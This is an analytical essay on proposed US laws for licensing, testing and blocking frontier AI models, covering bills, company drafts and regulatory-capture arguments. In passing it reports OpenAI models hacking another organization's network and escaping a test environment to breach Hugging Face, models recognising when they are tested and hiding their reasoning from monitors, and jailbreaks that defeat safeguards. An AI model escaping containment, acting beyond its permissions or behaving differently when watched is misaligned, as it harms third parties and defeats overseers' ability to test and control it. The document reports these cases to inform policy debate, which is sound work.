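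Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would have set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models above the same compute threshold. Developers would have had to take part before releasing a model, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the model would not have had to pass. The department would have used what it learned to recommend a permanent system to Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking Congress at the time to make developers disclose their test methods and plans for reducing risks before release, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that he did not endorse the bill.

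It seems sensible to start with tests nobody can fail, because officials can learn what the tests measure before a company's product depends on them. Schiff's bill skips that stage. He could reply that CAISI has been running voluntary tests of models for some time and that models have improved far faster than Congress has legislated.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of more powerful models and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

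The argument for a ban is that a license is only useful if a regulator can recognize a safe model. Sanders says the companies' leaders admit they do not fully understand their technology. If nobody can check whether people would keep control of a superintelligent system, regulators could only guess whether to approve it, and the harm from one wrong guess might be permanent.

Under a ban, officials would still have to judge whether a new model has one of the listed traits, and its developer will argue that it does not. Making that judgment requires much the same tests as licensing. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI, which would be a serious problem if Congress meant to stop only future systems. An American ban also would not bind developers in China. Sanders wants such systems banned worldwide, but Congress can do little about foreign developers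 without an international agreement.

### The safety case for approval before release

Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no say in its release. Unlike a customer who buys a flawed phone, a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with the developer. The developer earns the revenue from an early launch and outsiders bear much of the risk, so even a well-run company has a reason to launch somewhat too soon.

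Courts normally deal with this problem through liability, making companies pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more than officials about their own risks, and that it is cheaper to run because courts get involved only after an accident. He found regulation more useful when a company could not pay for all the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

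Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and its developer has $10 billion in assets. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. A $1 billion safety measure that removed the danger would be well worth it for society, but liability alone would give the developer no financial reason to pay for it. The gap between expected harm and expected loss is smaller for the richest developers, but some harms, such as an engineered epidemic, could exceed even their assets.

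Money also cannot undo some of these harms. For example, a regulator who waits for proof of damage from a pathogen recipe will act too late, because the recipe will already have spread. Delaying a release by a month means losing a month of benefits, but the developer can still launch afterward.

Requiring approval before release would also give developers a reason to cooperate with the regulator. A developer that cannot sell its model until the regulator is satisfied wants to hand over the evidence quickly, while one facing a possible blocking order gains time by answering questions slowly. If rival companies needed the same approval, each would have less reason to cut its testing short for fear that the other will launch first. This effect would be weaker with foreign rivals, who could sell abroad without American approval.

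Before Schiff introduced his bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders in a September letter for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They did not specifically ask for a license. But someone has to stop models that fail a binding standard, and checking them before release is the surest way to do that.

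### Delay, liability and what a license would miss

The clearest drawback of a license is that safe and useful models arrive later. This matters particularly in cybersecurity, because engineers repairing flaws need the same skill at finding them as attackers, who could use a foreign or stolen model without waiting. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, defenders lost tools they were already using. A slow license would cause a similar loss with every new model, but the loss would be harder to notice because nobody would have used the model yet.

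Giving defenders early access would reduce this drawback, but somebody would have to choose them, and the secrecy around the trusted-partner list shows how badly that choice can be handled.

A license would also miss some dangers. In July, OpenAI models broke into another organization's network during an internal evaluation and without instructions, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand. A rule about release would not have prevented this. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its cosigners also want models examined before internal use. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would require testing at that stage, while Schiff's bill would require approval before release.

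Supporters of liability argue that it would also cover internal accidents, and that the developer, who knows the model best, would decide which precautions are worth the money. Because a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same behavior could easily have caused one. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money. Congress could also require insurance, which would give an insurer a reason to inspect the model.

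Both ideas would improve incentives, but they depend on warning signs. Weil's approach needs a smaller accident to happen first and a court to estimate how bad it might have been. Insurers have little past data for pricing an AI catastrophe, and no policy would cover unlimited losses. Liability therefore seems the better tool for ordinary and moderately large harms, but some check before release is hard to replace when the first accident could bankrupt the developer. Congress can combine liability with such a check, as the SAFE AI Act would by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders.

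### Whether tests can support a yes or a no

If dangerous models are rare, even a fairly accurate test would lead the regulator to refuse many harmless ones. Suppose 10 out of 200 models are dangerous. A test that detects 80% of the dangerous models would flag 8 and miss 2. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 190 harmless models, that adds another 19. The regulator would then refuse 27 models, only 8 of them dangerous.

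That may still be worthwhile. Suppose each of the 19 false alarms costs $500 million in delay, or $9.5 billion in total, and each dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. Stopping 8 dangerous models then avoids $40 billion in expected harm. If the chance is only 1%, the benefit falls to $4 billion and the license costs more than it saves, even before counting the delay to the models it approves. Much of the dispute over licensing depends on that probability, which nobody has reliably estimated.

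Current tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model writes a working attack on a power grid's software, regulators know it has that ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it poorly. Anthropic's checks before launch missed the jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 within days. To get a license, a developer has to show that the model is safe enough, which is the harder thing to prove.

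More testing gives only limited assurance against rare failures. If a failure never appears in *n* independent trials, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 100,000 requests, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even then, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could produce almost 1,000 such answers daily. Most would probably do no damage, but an attacker who knows how to ask can cause failures far more often than they would occur by chance.

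The rule also depends on models behaving the same way in tests as in use, which is getting harder to assume. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), found that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Testers will therefore have less reasoning to check for signs that a model has noticed the test.

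If a model recognizes a test, good results could be misleading, although the model will not necessarily behave worse afterward. Repeating the same test would not correct the error. Testers can make tests more realistic or study the model's internal workings, but neither method yet lets a regulator rule out the problem.

Test evidence is probably good enough to justify some refusals, such as rejecting a model that gives substantial new help with a biological weapon and whose safeguards fail easily. It is not good enough to justify a permanent, unconditional approval. A license that began with a limited hosted release and allowed wider release as evidence came in would depend less on the tests, because officials would also have records of how people used the model. The Romney framework's tiers were a step toward such a license, although they depended more on risk before release than on experience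 after it.

### How drug approval compares

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to show that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. That evidence normally comes from controlled trials, in which some patients get the drug and others get a placebo or an existing treatment. The trials usually take years, and the FDA's review then takes about ten months to a year, or a few months less for a priority drug.

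The FDA sometimes approves unsafe drugs and delays useful ones. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that 32% of 222 new drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a significant safety problem, such as a new prominent warning, although manufacturers withdrew only three. The effect of delay is harder to measure. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Other countries saw a decline too, so the law probably explains only part of it.

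Officials also have reasons to prefer wrongly refusing a product over wrongly approving one. Patients harmed by an approved drug can appear before Congress, while those who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it would have helped. An AI regulator would probably lean toward refusing releases for the same reason, unless powerful developers pressed it to approve them.

Drug trials have the same statistical limit as AI tests. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be as high as one in 1,000. The FDA accepts this and relies on reports from doctors and manufacturers after approval. Commerce would need a similar reporting system, though a single rare failure of an AI model could hurt thousands of people rather than one patient.

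The comparison with drug approval fails in other ways that matter for Schiff's bill. A pill has the same ingredients in the trial and in the pharmacy, but after a model is released, customers can connect it to new tools and attackers keep looking for prompts that defeat its safeguards. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior, which a disease cannot do. The FDA has to ask whether a drug works because patients often can't tell, whereas a software company can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code. An AI regulator could therefore let customers judge whether a model is useful and focus on whether it is dangerous.

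The most awkward difference from drug approval is timing. A successful drug can stay in use for decades, so a year's review is a small part of its life. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If Commerce took as long as the FDA, a developer would have replaced a model several times in its own laboratory before getting permission to sell it. To avoid this, Commerce would have to decide within weeks, without anything like the years of trials behind an FDA decision.

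## Bills that give the government early access or the power to block a model

Unlike the MONITOR Act, several proposals in Congress would let a developer release a model unless the government intervenes. The mildest would give the NSA three weeks of access to a model but no power to block its release. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, comes close to requiring a license.

### The SAFE AI Act

On November 19, 2026, Representatives Don Beyer (D-VA), Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said the sponsors still wanted advice on the text, so the details could change before they introduce the bill. An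 unrelated Senate bill with the same short name would ban certain AI models from federal agencies, according to AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026).

Hashim and colleagues report that, under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts leave the testing to private verifiers.

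An evaluator inside the company would know about a new model long before an outside agency did, but officials who work at a company every day may start to adopt its point of view. Federal examiners already work on site at the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's bank supervision and found its examiners too deferential. AI evaluators would face the same pressure, and many could earn far more by working for the company they were checking.

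Jacobs described the blocking power more narrowly in November, as an emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A model that makes it somewhat easier to design a pathogen might be unacceptably dangerous without posing an immediate danger. If the final text uses the broader test, the secretary could block many more releases.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when the developer holds most of the evidence. If the draft removes that requirement, a company hacked by a model acting on its own would only have to show that the model did it. The rule might not help someone attacked by a criminal using the model, because the model would be doing what its user intended.

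Hashim and colleagues think the most important part is the power to slow AI development itself. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on inputs such as computing power. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Under this wording, companies would propose the limits themselves, and it is unclear whether CAISI could reject a limit as too loose.

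Officials could check a limit on computing power fairly easily, but a company with better training methods could still improve its models quickly. A limit on capabilities is closer to what the sponsors care about, but a developer doesn't know exactly how capable a model will be until training is finished. The developer would have to keep testing the model during training and stop before it exceeded the limit.

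Growth limits could also keep the leading companies in their current order. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a rival scores 80. If neither may improve by more than 20% a year, the leader could reach about 173 after three years and the rival 138, so the gap would grow from 20 points to 35. CAISI could avoid this by limiting only models that surpass the best existing one, which would let the rival catch up.

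Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Several more generations of models could come out before the evaluators started work. But the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, so for well over a year he could stop a model without federal standards to measure it against, much as Secretary Lutnick did in June. CAISI needs time to hire evaluators and write tests, but Congress could have it start earlier with the few largest companies.

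### The Secure AI Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, on July 21. The bill would require a company to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into commerce. The June executive order allows up to 30 days, but participation is voluntary. Under the bill, the company would have to provide everything needed to run the model, including its weights. The NSA could then test the model on classified systems without the company watching, but a second copy of the weights would give spies another place to steal them from.

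The bill covers a model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It has no compute threshold, so it would cover dangerous models too small to meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold. But a startup would find it harder to tell whether the law applied to its model, since almost any capable model could become more dangerous with enough modification.

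A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the tests for applying this definition. Some of its members would come from AI companies. They could not vote on matters from which their employers would "directly and materially benefit", but the benefit from a test that happens to cover a competitor's model might not count as direct.

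After testing a model, the NSA would offer security advice that the developer could ignore. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill has no process for settling disagreements over the results. A developer that gave access on time could therefore launch on day 22 even if the NSA had found something alarming.

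A developer that gave the NSA access late would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's "voluntary security guidance", so the fine would keep growing until the NSA wrote its advice. The developer would first get seven days to fix the violation, but it could do so only by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access, which is impossible once the weights have been published. For a company that hosts its model and has $60 billion in revenue over three years, the minimum daily fine is only about 0.2% of a day's revenue, although the bill sets no maximum.

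The bill would also let operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that write their software, try a model on their own systems in a secure NSA testing environment before its release. This would give defenders much of the benefit that trusted partners got in June, with less of a commercial head start.

The Secure AI Development Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) listed no cosponsors for the bill in August. King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

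### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. They cited an incident that month in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from the company's closed test environment and hacked into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* described the hack as inadvertent and autonomous. The sponsors also cited the government's action against Anthropic, for which they said the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

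The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The response would have to match the severity of the incident. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records that investigators need.

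The bill has no waiting period, so it wouldn't delay a launch. A slowdown order is a useful addition to a full shutdown because it could hinder an automated attack that needs millions of requests while leaving a hospital some access to the same model. It would be much less effective against a user who needs only a few good answers.

It is unclear how well the bill addresses the accident that prompted it. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the government's power as applying to deployed systems, but the OpenAI model escaped during a test. A model can also break into a network faster than the secretary can consult two other officials. The duty to maintain a working switch may therefore prevent more damage than the secretary's power to order its use, if that duty covers models in testing.

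The Kill Switch Act could also conflict with the July FRONTIER Act, which would make Commerce's emergency procedure the only federal way to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both, it would have to decide which department was in charge. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that it had no timetable for a vote.

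### The Senate negotiations

The talks with the most powerful participants were in the Senate and involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Reuters soon published some of the terms, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

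According to Stan's summary of the Reuters report, the bill would have imposed a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could have challenged those decisions in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

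A duty of care concerns how a company behaves, so a developer that took sensible precautions might satisfy it and still produce a dangerous model. The blocking power would cover that case. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. A final bill limited to those risks would not cover the hacking skills that led to this year's action against Anthropic.

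The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. *Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, considers both CAISI and private verification organizations strong options. The choice matters more when the government can block a release, because a court would probably look closely at the test results. CAISI's results would carry official weight, but the White House's growing influence over the agency would give a developer grounds to question them.

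By September 16, there was almost no chance of passing a law before the midterm elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold that because there was no bipartisan agreement yet, the committee could consider a bill only in the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. He said this frustrated him.

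In late September, Cruz also blocked the AI Safety Board bill, which had a 45-day review period. That is more than twice as long as the period in Warner's bill and about a third of the roughly four months between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if it ended on time, the review might keep a developer from selling its best model for a third of the time before a better one replaces it.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed her own framework in October. It may matter more next year, because she will probably become the committee's chair when Democrats take control. As of early December, the Senate negotiators do not appear to have announced an agreement, and every bill Congress has not passed will expire in early January.

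The next Congress will start with more interest in the subject. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. People who want guardrails may still disagree about whether an official should be able to block a model's release.

### What happens if officials do nothing

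| Proposal | Trigger | Waiting period | Decision-maker | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal use or release | No fixed period reported | Secretary of commerce | Federal safety standards; unacceptable danger | Sponsors promise "due process" |
| Secure AI Act | Introducing a covered model into commerce | 21 days | Developer, after giving the NSA access | None for release | Developer can contest registration |
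| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | None | Secretary of homeland security | Response must match severity | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Release of a highly advanced model | Not reported | Government; details unsettled | Model judged unsafe | Federal court |

If a bill doesn't mention appeals, a developer could normally still challenge a final order under the Administrative Procedure Act.

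A shortage of testers hurts different people depending on whether the law lets a developer launch its model when the testing deadline passes. Suppose testers need 35 days to examine a model but the law allows 21. If the developer may then launch, the public bears the risk of any problems the testers would have found in the last two weeks. If the developer must wait for a license, it loses two weeks of sales and its customers wait for a better product.

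The deadline also affects how developers and testers behave before it arrives. A developer that can launch on day 22 has little reason to help the testers finish, and might even gain from sending them badly organized files. The testers would want to start with the most worrying models, because they know the rest will come out anyway. A license requirement would instead give the developer a reason to help the testers finish.

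A fixed wait could cost a developer little if the NSA tested the model while the company did its own final checks. But 21 days would be expensive for a small lab with nothing else to sell, whereas a large company could keep selling its previous model. A small lab that had spent $300 million over three years would, at the same rate, spend almost $6 million more during the wait. The wait would be longer if late changes to the model restarted the 21 days, and Warner's bill does not address whether they would.

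Letting officials extend the deadline would help with difficult cases. If delay would cost a developer $5 million a day, another week of testing costs it $35 million. That is worthwhile if the week has more than about a 1-in-1,400 chance of preventing $50 billion in damage. But officials could use the same calculation to justify another week after that. The chance of finding something should fall as more tests come back clean, so a sensible law would require officials to explain what new evidence they expect from each extension.

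### When a waiting period becomes a license

Under American securities law, a company's registration to sell shares to the public normally takes effect automatically after 20 days. Nearly every company adds a standard clause postponing that date until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declares the registration effective, because the SEC can stop an offering and few companies want to sell shares while its staff still has objections. Companies have mostly relied on the automatic rule when the staff was not available to object. Some did so in October 2025, when a government shutdown left the SEC with too few staff to review their filings.

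AI developers might do the same under Warner's bill. A company could lawfully launch on day 22 over the NSA's objections, but Commerce could respond with export controls, as it did against Anthropic. Critics such as Conner already see a de facto license, so a compulsory waiting period would not satisfy them unless Congress also limited the other powers officials can use against a developer that refuses to wait.

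Control over when the 21-day period starts can have the same effect. Warner's bill requires a developer to provide the software libraries needed to run its model. If the NSA said on day 20 that a library was missing, it could argue that the 21 days had never begun. Congress could prevent this by giving the agency two or three days to identify missing files and starting the 21 days after that.

If the secretary of commerce may block any model that seems unsafe, an agency that has run out of time could ask for an order simply because its tests are incomplete. The law would then work like a licensing requirement whenever testers were busy. Requiring positive evidence of danger would prevent this, and a specific threshold would help too. Anthropic's draft bill sets a threshold much like the FRONTIER Act's, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). But if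 officials need strong evidence, some dangerous models will be released because nobody had time to find the evidence.

The right to go to court gives a developer limited protection because the model would usually stay off the market during the case. A judge can suspend an order before the case ends, but may hesitate when officials cite national security.

Merger law puts more of this burden on the government. Companies planning a large merger usually notify officials and wait 30 days. If officials ask for more documents, the companies may need months to supply them and must then wait another 30 days. After that, officials can block the deal only by persuading a judge.

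Congress could use a similar rule for AI by letting the secretary block a model for perhaps two weeks and requiring a court order for any longer block. The government would then have to act quickly and show its evidence, while a judge could still keep a dangerous model off the market. The court would have to move unusually fast and handle classified evidence. It would probably also need independent technical advisers, because it would have little time to understand technical questions on which experts may disagree.

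## Anthropic's draft bill and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic has asked Congress to require a court order before the government can block a model. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on October 16, 2026, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text among lawmakers, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Critics had long said that Anthropic wanted regulation to hold back its competitors. After the leak, several AI safety advocates instead accused it of writing a bill that would protect its own models from the government.

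### What Commerce would have to prove

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

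An independent evaluator would examine the developer's models. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If the evaluator found an imminent risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce would then take the evidence to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., where a judge would decide whether to stop the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

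The court process is demanding. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, although courts usually give an agency's technical judgment some weight. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

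The draft would still give Commerce new power, because no current statute clearly lets it stop an American company from serving Americans. But it would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on catastrophic-risk grounds, so a dangerous model could arguably become harder to block than it is today.

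It is unclear whether the draft would prevent another order like the one in June. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, that the bill "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If he is right, Commerce could still send Anthropic another export-control letter after the bill became law. Commerce could also argue that such a letter does not suspend a model, since the June order never formally applied to Americans.

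Cimino compared the court process to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the secretary of labor also has to ask a district court for an order, but the judge can grant one for up to five days without first hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that workplace accidents are an ordinary harm, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterward.

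### A borderline case

Suppose an evaluator finds a jailbreak that lets a hosted model called Osprey carry out a complete ransomware attack on a company that processes payments for hospitals. The damage threshold would be fairly easy to meet. A 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, one such company, cost its owner, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion. Cyberattacks are also one of the three dangers the draft covers.

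The hard question is whether the threat is imminent. Commerce can show that anyone who knows the jailbreak could start an attack tonight, but it may not know of anybody who plans to. The developer says it will have a fix in ten days. A judge might block Osprey if "imminent" means an attack could come at any moment, but would let it stay on sale if the word means an attack is on its way.

If the chance of a $3 billion attack before the fix is 5%, the expected damage is $150 million. A ten-day shutdown at $10 million a day would cost the developer $100 million, and hospitals that use Osprey would lose something too. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Most judges would consider the harm from leaving it available anyway, since Commerce has to prove it, but a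 one-sided instruction could still decide a case this close.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend Osprey after a preliminary determination and then defend the decision at a hearing. The model would be off the market while the two sides argued about what "imminent" means, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would normally stay on sale during that dispute.

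### How the draft differs from Anthropic's June framework

An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the bill represents the proposals in the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) had published on June 10. The framework covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would therefore apply in full to an entrant that spent $4 billion over three years and had hardly any sales. The FRONTIER Act would put the same company in its lowest tier.

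In June, Anthropic offered policymakers several ways to stop a dangerous model. A government agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court, limit it to specified violations, or require it to hold all equally capable models to the same standard. In an emergency, a restriction could take effect at once and lapse if a court did not uphold it.

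Of these options, the October draft chooses the one that restricts the government most, and it omits much of what would have made the evaluators reliable. The framework warned that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggested that officials license evaluators, rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random. Under the draft, evaluators can certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had praised the FRONTIER Act, predicted that evaluators would compete to sell the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

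The framework also said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law at least matched the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing. The draft would override some state laws without including those measures. Cimino said the company would revise this part, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He also said some members of Congress hesitate to support a bill that doesn't constrain state or federal regulation. This may be a fair account of the politics, but a company that wants a strong law would normally open negotiations with a stronger text than it expects to get.

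Hashim does credit the draft with some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including good rules on company security and ways to deal with automated AI research and models that escape containment.

### OpenAI's blueprint and what each company would gain

OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law on June 2. The company wants Congress to adopt the common elements of laws in California, New York and Illinois and override state laws on the same risks. CAISI would have to test frontier models before release but could not block them or delay their release past a deadline.

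OpenAI would mainly gain predictability from this, because it would follow one set of rules and know how long testing could delay a launch. In return, it would have to hire an auditor every year and accept liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. Liability could be the most expensive part, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint states it as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to work out the standard.

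The October draft would give Anthropic court protection against an administration that has tried to blacklist it and has restricted two of its models. OpenAI and Google would get the same protection, though they have had less need for it. Most of the new duties would cost Anthropic little, because it already publishes risk reports and has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access. A competitor that did less testing would have to spend more to catch up.

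### Amodei's plan for a waiting period

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law much more ambitious than either document (Amodei, 2026). Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government involvement in the pace of development. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

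The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It applies to the developer's own research, so it would not by itself delay a release. At OpenAI's recent pace, the wait could take up half to three-quarters of the time between two such models. The slowdown would be smaller than that suggests, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

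Which company would lose most depends on how the law measures "much stronger", much as with the SAFE AI Act's growth limits. If the law compares a new model with the best one in existence, a rival that is catching up doesn't have to wait, and Anthropic, as one of the leaders, would give up part of its advantage. If the law compares the model with the same company's previous one, the rival has to wait after a large jump, even though the leader is already using a better model. That rule might protect Anthropic's advantage.

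Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors evidently did not think the plan would ruin the company, but one morning's trading so soon after a stock market debut is weak evidence for anything more.

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted much more. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likened the 14 days to barely touching the brakes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called for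 pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. His organization, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | New power to stop a model | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI, plus a yearly outside audit | None | Until CAISI finishes or its deadline passes |
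| Anthropic's June framework | Developer and an outside evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option | None |
| Anthropic's October draft | An outside evaluator | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | None |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | Government could block risky training | 60 to 90 days before use in AI research |

### The argument that Anthropic wants protection from competitors

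The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of regulatory capture in 1971, when he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He used the term again to describe Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Patriot Post, a conservative website, made a similar point in *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) by asking who would benefit most from Amodei's rules.

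Part of the argument is about fixed costs. If evaluators, security and the staff to manage them cost $20 million a year, compliance takes 0.04% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue and 4% for one that has just reached $500 million. An incumbent can therefore benefit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more.

Regulators also depend on the leading companies for expertise. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an agency which keeps updating its standards is continuously open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. This can happen without bad faith, since Anthropic's engineers may propose a test that suits Anthropic's safeguards because it is the one they know how to write.

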